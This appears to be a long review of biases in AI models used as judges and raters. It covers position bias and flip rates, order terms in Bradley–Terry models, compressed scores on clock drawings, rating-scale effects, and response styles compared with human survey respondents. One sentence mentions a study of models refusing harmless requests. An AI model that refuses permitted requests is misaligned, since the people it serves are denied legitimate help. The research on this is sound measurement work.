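*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured flips on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer is often superficially appealing. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had a flip rate of 0.320, while four releases of the much stronger MiniMax M2 series had rates between 0.117 and 0.147.

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Soumik, 2026) instead describes position bias as negligible, at no more than 0.04 for any of five models. This figure is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second, measured on 50 pairs of identical answers where the judge could declare a tie. A score of 0.04 means that one slot won two more comparisons than the other.

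Comparing an answer with itself is a poor test of position bias because a judge can detect that the two are identical and return a tie. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested the same judges on identical answers and on pairs of different answers, with verdicts from −2 (the second answer is much better) to +2 (the first is much better). DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B returned ties in 95.8 and 99.6 percent of comparisons between identical answers. When the answers differed, position still moved each judge's average verdict by 0.33 towards whichever answer came second. A third judge, Nemotron, showed bias in both tests, with a shift of 0.89 towards the first answer on pairs of different answers.

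Soumik's results on LLMBar also point to more order sensitivity than 0.04 suggests. One strategy in the comparison judges each pair in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts differ. This cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4 to 62.3 percent, because LLMBar always has a better answer and a tie counts as an error. The lost points are pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly in one order but not in the other. Its verdict must therefore have changed on at least 11 percent of the pairs, or about 22 percent if the original order gave the correct verdict in half of those cases, which is no better than the MiniMax judges.

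Raw flip rates overstate position bias because they include verdicts that would have changed anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the flip rate on repetition from the flip rate after swapping the answers. Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8 percent of its verdicts when the answers were swapped and about 9 percent when the same prompt was repeated, which leaves about 6 points attributable to position.

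| Study | Pairs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Chatbot answers against a fixed baseline (MTBench) | Inconsistent verdicts after swapping | 0.18 to 0.43 |
| Yang and colleagues | Adversarial pairs with a better answer | Flips after swapping | 0.320 (1.7B model); 0.117 to 0.147 (MiniMax) |
| Soumik | Identical answers, ties allowed | First-slot wins minus second-slot wins | At most 0.04 |
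| Lukassen and colleagues | Preferred and rejected answers, no ties | Flips on swapping minus flips on repetition | At most 0.06 (2026 judges); 0.37 and 0.21 (2024 judges) |

Lukassen and colleagues' comparison gives the best evidence that position bias has shrunk, because it used the same prompts for judges from both years and allowed for random changes. None of their five LLM judges from 2026 exceeded 6 flips per 100 beyond chance. The improvement did not extend to typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. All eight had a position bias, up to 24 flips per 100, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore the order.

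### Order effects in human surveys

Survey researchers call the human counterpart of position bias a response-order effect. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin analysed an experiment in the General Social Survey, a large American interview survey. Respondents picked the qualities they thought most desirable in a child from a card listing 13. They picked a quality more often when it was near the top of the card, and the effect was strongest among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people tend to favour the last ones instead.

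Krosnick set out a general explanation in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). A careful respondent works out what the question means, searches memory, forms a judgement and chooses the option that fits it best. Many people save effort by settling for the first acceptable option. Krosnick calls this satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Readers of a printed list see the top options first and may stop there. In a spoken list, each new option interrupts any thought about the one before, so listeners think most about the last. People satisfice more when the question is hard and when they have less ability or motivation.

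Difficulty and ability play similar roles in judges. Close pairs produce more flips, and among the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tended to flip less often (a correlation of −0.957). Krosnick also argued that people tend to look for reasons in favour of an option rather than against it, which benefits whichever option they consider first. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict could do something similar if it starts by making a case for one answer.

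Motivation and the mechanics of reading and listening explain position bias much less well in models than in people. A model does not get bored over a long questionnaire, and it processes both answers in full before it gives a verdict. The first answer also remains available while the model processes the second, whereas a person listening to spoken options may have half forgotten the first.

Krosnick's account also predicts the direction of the effect from how respondents receive the options. Judges all receive written text, yet the direction of their bias differs. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent results for Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 794 favoured the second slot both times and one favoured the first. Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4-mini reversed direction between tasks, with 97 percent of its flips favouring the first slot on the school texts and 3 percent on student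 essays.

A more direct test would compare pairs of good answers with pairs of bad ones. A judge that picks the first acceptable answer should favour the first slot much more when both answers are good than when neither is acceptable.

It is hard to say whether people would be more consistent than models on the same task. In the study by Feng and colleagues, twenty graduate students gave inconsistent verdicts on 14.5 percent of the easier pairs and 33.2 percent of the harder ones. But a different student judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and don't measure how often one person changes a verdict when the order is reversed.

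### Adding an order term

Running both orders provides enough information to estimate the size of the bias and remove it. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each candidate a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order effect for each judge:

log-odds that A wins when first = (q_A − q_B) + β

log-odds that A wins when second = (q_A − q_B) − β

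The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so an even chance has log-odds of zero. q_A and q_B are the qualities of the candidates as the judge sees them, and β is positive for a judge that favours the first slot. Half the sum of the two log-odds is the quality gap, and half the difference is the order effect.

Suppose a judge compares two chatbots' answers to many questions. Chatbot A wins 80 percent of the time when its answer is first and 50 percent when it is second. The log-odds are 1.386 and 0. Their average, 0.693, is the quality gap, and half their difference, also 0.693, is the order effect. Without the order effect, A would win with log-odds of 0.693, or 66.7 percent of the time.

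Plain averaging gives A a win rate of 65 percent. Counting changed verdicts as ties, with half a win for each side, always gives the same result as averaging, because a candidate that wins in only one order gets half a point either way. Discarding changed verdicts instead raises A's win rate to 80 percent if the verdicts in the two orders are independent, because A wins both 40 percent of the time and B wins both 10 percent. A's log-odds of winning are then 1.386, twice the true gap.

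The average is close to the corrected figure here because the order effect is moderate. With the same quality gap and an order effect of 3, A would win 97.6 percent of the time when first and 9.1 percent when second, for an average of 53.3 percent. Averaging would still identify the better candidate, but a developer comparing two judges might think they disagreed about the size of A's lead when only their position bias differed. Cai and colleagues also note that averaged win rates generally do not fit a Bradley–Terry model, because their log-odds do not add up along a chain of comparisons. For a league table of many candidates, including the order term in the model is therefore better than averaging first.

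The model also explains why verdicts on close pairs flip when the answers swap positions. If a judge returns probabilities and picks the likelier winner, its verdict changes only when the quality gap is smaller than the order effect. With β = 0.693, a verdict for the first slot can flip only if its probability was below 80 percent. Jev, a typed decision model, shows roughly this pattern. In results that Lukassen and colleagues cite, it reversed 46 percent of the verdicts to which it had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

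A developer can estimate β without running every pair in both orders. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the quality gaps cancel and the three log-odds add up to 3β. But if every candidate comes first against the same baseline, and there are no other comparisons, a preference for the first slot can't be distinguished from a weak baseline. The candidates are still ranked correctly, but their win rates against the baseline are wrong.

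Other fixed orders can distort the ranking itself. Gondara and colleagues ran tournaments that always put the first-listed candidate in the first slot. With four candidates, Nemotron selected the first-listed one 67.5 percent of the time and DeepSeek selected the last-listed one 44.6 percent of the time, although listing order was almost unrelated to quality.

### What swapping cannot fix

Swapping the order of the answers cannot recover a preference that never appears in the judge's verdicts. A judge that always picks the first slot gives every candidate the same average, and its log-odds of picking a given answer are positive infinity in one order and negative infinity in the other. More often, a judge has a usable preference only when the two answers differ clearly in quality. A developer who keeps a winner only when both orders agree therefore discards the close pairs, which can be much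 of the data. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reports that one judge of edited images reversed 60.9 percent of its verdicts when the order was swapped and 10.5 percent when the comparison was repeated.

The loss matters less for a ranking than for a single decision. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B kept its choice in 22 percent of the school-text pairs, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings agreed about equally well with the teachers' (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69), because pairs far apart in quality provide most of the information about rank. A judge that decides which of two similar answers enters a training set has no easier comparisons to rely on.

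Verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped can also be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges chose the correct answer in 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where swapping did not change their verdict, and in 47 to 51 percent of the others. Some errors persist in both orders because the judge is biased toward a feature of the answer itself. For example, four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, in either position.

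Scoring each answer separately avoids the effect of candidate order, but the judge's prompt still lists the scoring criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that changing the order of the criteria changed the top candidate on 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

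## How judges use rating scales

A judge that scores answers one at a time may use only part of the scale, giving middling scores to very good and very bad answers. It may also place the same answer at a different relative position when a developer changes the scale. These problems can occur separately. One judge may avoid the top and bottom of every scale, while another uses each full scale but places the same answer 40 percent of the way up one and 60 percent of the way up another.

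### Compressed scores for clock drawings

In the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. A clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score drawings by older Americans, using a short description of each score. The 597 drawings included 100 at each score from 1 to 5 and the 97 available at 0. A third of the drawings therefore belonged at the ends of the scale, so a model that rarely gave a 0 or a 5 would be misjudging many of them.

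GPT-5, the most accurate of the four models, still gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, and a 5 to only 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to just three of those 100. GPT-5's errors followed the same pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

This compression doesn't show in the usual summary figures. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92 percent of the drawings, and the best conventional image model, trained on scored drawings, did so on 91 percent. But a rater that used only two scores, giving a 1 to every drawing that humans scored 0, 1 or 2 and a 4 to every drawing they scored 3, 4 or 5, would be within one point every time. Its average error would be 397 ÷ 597, or 0.66 points, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.

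How much the compression matters depends on how the scores are used. Zhang and colleagues treat a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. Under that rule, a drawing scored 1 instead of 0 still indicates impairment, and one scored 4 instead of 5 still passes. GPT-5's most common errors would therefore not change the screening result, though they would matter to a clinic that treated a 0 more urgently than a 1. Gemini's errors often would change the result. It gave 3 or less to 72 percent of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, which looks like severity as well as compression.

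The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. They first added 30 scored drawings, five for each score, in case the models didn't know what a 0 or a 5 looked like. Separately, they removed the medical vocabulary, in case the models were avoiding extreme scores because these resembled a diagnosis.

| Prompt given to GPT-5 | Human 0s scored 0 | Human 5s scored 5 | Within one point | Average error |
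|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 22% | 92% | 0.67 |
| With 30 scored examples | 41% | 52% | 94% | 0.56 |
| Without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 87% | 0.82 |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and little at the bottom. Removing the medical terms made the scores worse overall.

### Habit or uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues conclude that score compression is an intrinsic tendency of current models. They suggest that training on human preferences may have passed on people's reluctance to give extreme ratings. That would make compression similar to a response style, but an uncertain rater that avoids large errors will also compress its scores, even without such reluctance.

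Suppose a rater thinks that a drawing has a 50 percent chance of deserving a 0, a 30 percent chance of deserving a 1 and a 20 percent chance of deserving a 2. The best answer is 0 if only exact matches count. If the aim is to keep the average squared error low, the best answer is 1, because the expected score is 0.7. More generally, the best straight-line rule for minimising squared error is:

estimate = μ + r(x − μ), where r = V_q / (V_q + V_e)

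In this formula, x is the rater's impression of the work, μ is the average quality of all the work, V_q is the variance of quality, and V_e is the variance of the errors in the rater's impressions. If equal numbers of drawings deserve each score from 0 to 5, μ is 2.5 and V_q is about 2.9. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, r is about 0.74. Drawings that deserve a 5 then get an average estimate of 4.4, and those that deserve a 0 get 0.6, which round to 4 and 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points instead, the average estimate for a 5 rises to 4.8.

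Compression also appears without a rating scale. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate numerical quantities. Every model overestimated the small quantities and underestimated the large ones. Because the task had no categories, this can't be explained by models avoiding the top and bottom ones.

GPT-5's errors on the clock drawings may have different causes at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 of those that people had scored 5. At the top end, then, GPT-5 apparently couldn't distinguish the 4s from the 5s, or else the human scores did not separate them reliably. Zhang and colleagues take the same counts as evidence that GPT-5 was able to give top scores and that its compression was not a failure of perception, but a rater that is merely reluctant to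 give a 5 should still give more 5s to the better drawings.

GPT-5 did distinguish the drawings at the bottom of the scale. It gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0 and to only two of the 100 that they scored 1. In the signal detection terms used earlier for yes/no verdicts, its sensitivity was about 1.7 and its criterion about +1.2, a strong bias against giving a 0. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would have given a 0 to about 80 percent of the human 0s and 20 percent of the human 1s. Changing the information in the prompt moved accuracy on the 5s between 5 and 52 percent, but accuracy on the 0s stayed between 35 and 41 percent, which fits this account.

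The model's reluctance to give a 0 could be a habit, a hedge against large errors, or the result of reading "not recognizable as a clock" generously because the prompt describes the image as a clock drawing. Testing the model on drawings that clearly deserve a 0 would help distinguish a habit from a hedge, since only a hedge should disappear when the correct score is obvious. With enough ratings, item response models that include a term for extreme responding can estimate such habits.

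Errors in the human scores can also make a judge's scores look compressed when they aren't. Suppose 80 percent of the variance in human essay scores reflects quality and the rest is error. Essays that people scored 100 points above average got there partly through error, and their true scores are on average only 80 points above. A perfect judge would therefore seem 20 points too severe on these essays, and 20 points too lenient on those that people scored 100 points below average.

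Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked for this effect. On Brazilian practice essays with a scale from 0 to 1,000, 12 judges scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored independently, sorting the essays by one person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. This kept errors in the scores used for sorting from affecting the comparison. All 11 judges still compressed their scores on two of the sets. Compression was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

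The clock study sorted its drawings by a single human score, so errors in that score may account for some of the apparent compression. Raters can also err only inward at the ends of the scale, because no drawing can score below 0 or above 5. Both problems also affect the trained image model, which erred toward the middle on 25.6 percent of the drawings, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore did compress its scores, but less than the raw counts suggest, and some of the difference between the models may be due to the image model having learned the human scorers' conventions.

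### Favourite numbers

Judges can also cluster their scores away from the middle of the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score of 5 to more than half of the answers it rated, while GPT-4o tended to give 4. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that models' scores for political texts bunched around arbitrary numbers.

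Licht and colleagues got better measurements by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Suppose a model gives one text a 55 percent chance of a 4 and a 45 percent chance of a 5, and gives another a 95 percent chance of a 4 and a 5 percent chance of a 5. Both texts get a 4 if the model reports its most likely score, but their weighted averages are 4.45 and 4.05. Averaging recovers differences that are lost in whole-number scores. It doesn't remove compression, because the average reaches an end of the scale only when the model is certain of that score. The probabilities are also unavailable for some commercial models.

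### The same text on a different scale

To measure how much the scale itself matters, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the same texts on 16 scales. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. They rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The scales differed in three ways:

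- **Format:** whole numbers only, or decimals as well.
- **Range:** 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Sign:** centred on zero, such as −5 to +5, or without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

The researchers converted every score to a position between 0 and 1 by subtracting the scale's minimum and dividing by its length. A 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a +2 on a scale from −5 to +5 both become 0.7. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of the three ways, and divided the positions into three equal categories (low, middle and high).

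| What changed | Average shift | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding explains some of the shift in scores when judges are allowed to use decimals. A three-point scale offers only the positions 0, 0.5 and 1, so if a judge's opinions were spread evenly, rounding alone would move them by an average of 0.125. Allowing decimals on that scale shifted scores by 0.146, slightly more than rounding would. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for a shift of about 0.013, but the observed shift was 0.078. Random variation probably explains part of the remainder, because the measured shift includes any changes that repeating the same prompt would cause.

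Neither explanation accounts for the toxicity scores. Depending on what the researchers altered, 29 to 40 percent of comments changed toxicity category, compared with 13 to 15 percent for political leaning and 8 to 10 percent for sentiment. When the models could use decimals, they put 12 to 22 percent of comments in the high category on scales without negative numbers, and 47 to 52 percent on scales centred on zero.

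Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale started below it. A judge that did this would squeeze all its scores into the upper half of the scale. A comment that scored 4 on the 0 to 10 scale would score +2 on the −5 to +5 scale, which would move its position from 0.4 to 0.7. Any comment above the low category on the first scale would be in the high category on the second.

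People are also less likely to choose the lower half of a scale when its numbers are negative. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reported a survey of 1,032 German adults who rated their success in life from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". On a scale from 0 to 10, 34 percent chose a number from 0 to 5. On a scale from −5 to +5 with the same labels, only 13 percent chose the equivalent numbers, from −5 to 0. After conversion to the same scale, the average rating was 6.4 for the first version and 7.3 for the second.

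According to Schwarz and colleagues, this happens because the numbers change how people interpret the labels. Next to a 0, "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success, but next to a −5 it suggests failure. The effect was just as strong when students rated their parents, so embarrassment about giving oneself a negative number probably doesn't explain it. In another experiment, students read about a man who had rated his satisfaction with his health. They guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month if his answer was −4 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 1.0 times if it was the equivalent 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. A follow-up study, *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (Schwarz et al., 1994), found the same effect in ratings of politicians collected by post and by telephone.

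Schwarz and colleagues recommend scales with negative numbers for qualities that have two opposite poles, and scales that start at zero for qualities that are simply present to a greater or lesser degree. Jo and colleagues give the same advice for language models. Success, for example, has a natural opposite in failure, but toxicity has no obvious opposite, so negative toxicity scores have no clear meaning.

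### Rubrics, reasoning and the choice of model

In tests by Jo and colleagues, detailed rubrics barely changed how sensitive judges' scores were to the design of the rating scale. The rubrics divided each quality into several parts, such as insults and threats for toxicity, and changed the sensitivity to each feature of the scale by no more than 0.007. Rubrics specify what the judge should look for, so this suggests that the instability comes instead from converting a judgement into a number.

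In the three models with downloadable weights, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning level reduced the average shift slightly, by 0.006 to 0.016. It also reduced the share of texts that changed category by 2.6 percentage points for sign changes and 1.1 for format changes, but did not reduce it for range changes. For Qwen3.8 27B, changing the range moved 19.1 percent of texts to another category at the lowest reasoning level and 22.0 percent at the highest.

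Choosing a different model would not help much either. Differences between models explained 1.3 percent of the variation in how often texts changed category, while differences between tasks explained 58.9 percent. This sensitivity therefore comes mainly from the scale and the task, not from a response style of particular judges.

### Rubric order and score labels

Scores can change even when the scale keeps the same five levels. Li, Dou and colleagues used a prompt that described each score from 1 to 5, then reversed the descriptions, shuffled them, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. They ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most random variation. The table shows the share of scores that changed across four sets of chatbot answers.

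| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions run from 5 to 1 | 20–24% | 32–46% |
| Descriptions in random order | 19–28% | 34–37% |
| Letters E to A | 18–20% | 28–37% |
| Roman numerals i to v | 16–23% | 31–40% |

Most of the score changes from reversing the descriptions were small. On the largest set, 23.6 percent of GPT-4o's scores changed, by an average of about 1.2 points.

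Changing how a scale is presented can make a judge's scores more or less accurate. Roman numerals slightly improved GPT-4o's agreement with the reference scores on all four sets but reduced Qwen3-8B's on all four. Adding a model answer labelled as worth 5 points changed about 46 percent of GPT-4o's scores and made them more accurate. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1, but their mixed results better support testing each judge than adopting any particular format.

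Labels may have larger effects when a high score means something bad. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports tests at the Collective Intelligence Project in which models rated the same item for sexism. The average was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant the most sexism. Padolsey suggests that models have learned to associate high numbers with praise, as in five-star reviews, and so are less likely to give them to something bad. The letter scale also put the worst category first, so order could explain part of the difference.

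### Choosing a scale and checking its use

The simplest precaution is to use the same scale, with the same labels and order of descriptions, for all scores that will be compared. The toxicity results show that converting scores from different scales to percentages doesn't make them comparable.

The best rating scale depends on the task. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six models with twelve graduate students on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, all allowing decimals. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when two sets of scores have different averages or spreads. Overall agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale. The gap between the models' average scores and the students' ranged only from 11.1 to 12.2 percent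 of the scale. On the chatbot answers in MT-Bench, the 0-to-10 scale did best.

A developer can check whether a conclusion depends on the scale by scoring a sample twice on the chosen scale and once on another. As in the tests of position bias, the developer should subtract the changes between repeated runs from the changes between scales. The developer should also check whether the ranking of the systems under evaluation stays the same, since individual scores can change without affecting it.

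Detecting compression requires human scores and checking each quality level separately. A random sample may contain too few extreme cases. If 3 percent of the work deserves the lowest score, a sample of 200 items will include only about six of them. It is better to choose similar numbers of items at each level, as the clock study did, and then tabulate the judge's scores for each human score. If two people have scored the work, grouping the items by one person's scores and comparing the judge's scores with the other person's avoids the false compression that Sunkavalli describes.

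The table also shows which errors a developer can repair by converting the scores. If work that deserves a 0 usually gets a 1, and work that deserves a 1 usually gets a 2, moving the thresholds will recover most of the difference. (Rasch models add a check for disordered thresholds, a sign that some score is not the most likely one at any level of quality.) If work that deserves a 4 and work that deserves a 5 get the same mixture of scores, no conversion can separate them. Asking the judge to compare such items directly may work better. Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons gave better measurements than scores the models stated outright.

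## Whether models' response tendencies resemble those of human respondents

A judge that leans towards "yes" or avoids the ends of a scale looks a lot like a survey respondent with a response style. Researchers can test how far the resemblance goes by giving models questions with features known to affect people's answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues did this in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024) with nine models, seven built on Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5.

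The researchers took opinion questions from a large American survey panel and rewrote them in ways that shift human answers. For example, a choice between "more united" and "more divided" became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" In other versions, they reversed the order of the options or added a "don't know" option. As a control, they introduced typos and scrambled letters, which don't change how people answer.

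No model shifted in the human direction on all five types of rewording, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to misspellings. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but misspellings affected its answers to the questions used for three of the five types. People are easier to sway when they have no firm opinion, whereas the models were less likely to shift when they were more uncertain about the original question.

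The comparison had two weaknesses. The human results came from earlier experiments, which mostly used different questions. The study also measured how much a change of wording shifted each model's answers on average, which can't show whether a model has its own tendency that carries over from one question to the next. Testing for such a tendency requires many models, many questions and statements worded in both directions.

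### Trait and style in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality inventory of 300 statements and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Ten models were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and the other 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers presented each statement in a new conversation, and 40 to 60 percent of the statements for each trait were reversed.

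The main test compares each respondent's average answer to the normally worded statements with their average answer to the reversed ones. Suppose three people have no response style and trait levels of 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. They average 2, 3 and 4 on the normal statements and 4, 3 and 2 on the reversed ones, a correlation of −1. Now suppose three people all have a trait level of 3, but their response styles shift their answers by −1, 0 and +1. They average 2, 3 and 4 on both kinds of statement, a correlation of +1.

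Real groups differ in both respects. In the response equation, the expected averages are θ + b for normal statements and 2m − θ + b for reversed ones. If trait and style are independent and there are enough statements to average out the noise, the correlation is:

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of style across respondents and σ_θ² is the variance of the trait. The correlation ρ is negative when respondents differ more in trait than in style, and positive when they differ more in style. Rearranging the formula gives the share of the variation due to style, (1 + ρ) / 2.

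| Trait | People | 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Response style therefore accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number for all 300 statements. Without them, the share for models is still about 78 to 87 percent.

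These percentages describe differences between respondents, so they depend on how much the respondents differ in personality as well as in style. Developers train most assistants to be helpful, calm and agreeable, and style would also account for a high share of the differences among people with equally similar personalities. The percentages don't measure how large each model's style is. The proprietary models' styles were about as large as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

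Because noise inflates the estimate for an individual person, Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human respondent. All the models, including the proprietary ones, show stronger response styles than this average. However, averaging over thousands of people cancels their individual styles along with the noise, since some lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. This makes people look less biased than they are, so the true gap for the best models probably lies between the results of the individual and average comparisons.

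Larger models had slightly smaller response styles, but the correlation between style size and the logarithm of parameter count was never statistically significant. It ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait. Even the strongest correlation would explain only about 6 percent of the variation between models. Across all the questionnaires and tasks that could be compared, the proprietary models' styles were on average about half as large as those of the open models.

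Models could also produce a positive correlation without any response style if they missed the reversal. A model that treated "I keep my cool" as a sign of anxiety would give similar answers to both kinds of statement. Language models often have trouble with negation, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the test without the reversed statements that contained a negation. The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. Negation therefore does not explain the positive correlations for this inventory, though a weak model might still misread reversed statements that contain no negation.

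### Extreme, midpoint and agreeing answers

The inventory results concern only a lean in one direction, but two audits by the same researchers also measured how often models use the ends and the middle of the scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a 68-statement survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and position, and asked them to answer as each person would.

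On average, the models chose an end point 22 percentage points less often than the employees did and the midpoint 17 points more often, even though they were prompted to give answers across the full range of the scale. The models' answers for the same person also varied less from statement to statement, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 among the employees.

The second audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), extended the comparison to 47 generative models and 14 typed decision models. It reports how much the models' agreement differed from the employees', in units of the standard deviation among employees. A positive number means the models agreed more than the employees did with the statements as written, regardless of what the statements mean.

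| Respondent | Agreement overall | Normal statements | Reversed statements | Extreme answers | Midpoint answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.0% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.21 | +0.35 | +0.07 | 2.4% | 33% |
| Median of 47 generative models | +0.21 | −1.20 | +1.40 | 3% | 38% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 | 6% | 27% |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 | 20% | 35% |

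Overall agreement ranged from −0.54 to +1.26 among the 37 models in the first audit and from −0.27 to +3.54 among the decision models, but similar totals can have different causes. Solar Decide Flash agreed more than the employees with both regular and reversed statements, as an acquiescent respondent would. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed too much only with the reversed statements. For "I usually resist new ideas", it averaged 3.86 on a five-point scale, while the employees averaged 1.86. It apparently read many negative statements as positive ones, which is a failure of comprehension.

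The typical generative model agreed less than the employees did with normal statements and more with reversed ones. This pattern could come from answers being compressed towards the middle of the scale or from a less favourable attitude to work. The high rate of midpoint answers suggests that compression is at least part of the reason.

Compression in these audits may come mostly from the models' uncertainty about how each person would answer, rather than from a tendency to choose middle options. The profiles contained very little information about people's answers. A statistical model fitted to the profiles and answers of 163 other employees predicted those answers only 1.0 percent better than the overall frequency of each answer. Suppose a language model gives a person a 10 percent chance of answering 2, a 20 percent chance of 3, a 40 percent chance of 4 and a 30 percent chance of 5. The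 expected answer is 3.9, which rounds to 4. If the model reports the rounded figure for everyone with a similar profile, none of them gives a 5 in the synthetic sample.

The decision models' results support this explanation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used rounded expected answers for the table above, but also looked at the probabilities. Averaged over the 100 profiles, the probabilities were much closer to the distribution of employees' answers than the rounded answers were. The models had given the end points a reasonable probability, but rounding removed them from the answers.

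### Consistency across questions and over time

The personality inventory provides good evidence on two of the four tests of a response style, namely independence from content and differences between individuals. Its statements covered both ends of five traits, and the models differed widely, some leaning towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response style was stable in direction and size, but more so within a single questionnaire than between different questionnaires, or between questionnaires and tasks such as choosing a gamble. Styles were also about 70 percent larger on the measures of risk-taking than on the personality inventory. This resembles the evidence that people's acquiescence on one set of questions is sometimes a poor predictor of their acquiescence on another.

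In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about tendencies that language models really have, such as refusing harmless requests. Some questions were statements to rate, and others were short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's answers to one kind of questionnaire may therefore reveal little about its answers to another.

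The decision model Decider provides a little evidence that response style is stable over time. Between versions 1 and 1.1, its agreement score went from +1.08 to +1.09, and 98 percent of its rounded answers stayed the same. By contrast, GPT-6 Luna scored +0.53 when it wrote its answers and +1.48 when it served as a decision model. The prompts also differed, and the two services may not run the same underlying model, but a developer who knows only the model's name could easily assume that both services have the same response style.

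### Possible causes

The best-known explanation of human response styles is satisficing, in which respondents answer in ways that save effort. Researchers also point to fatigue, carelessness, politeness towards the interviewer and cultural norms about how strongly to express an opinion. Each of these has at most a loose counterpart in a language model.

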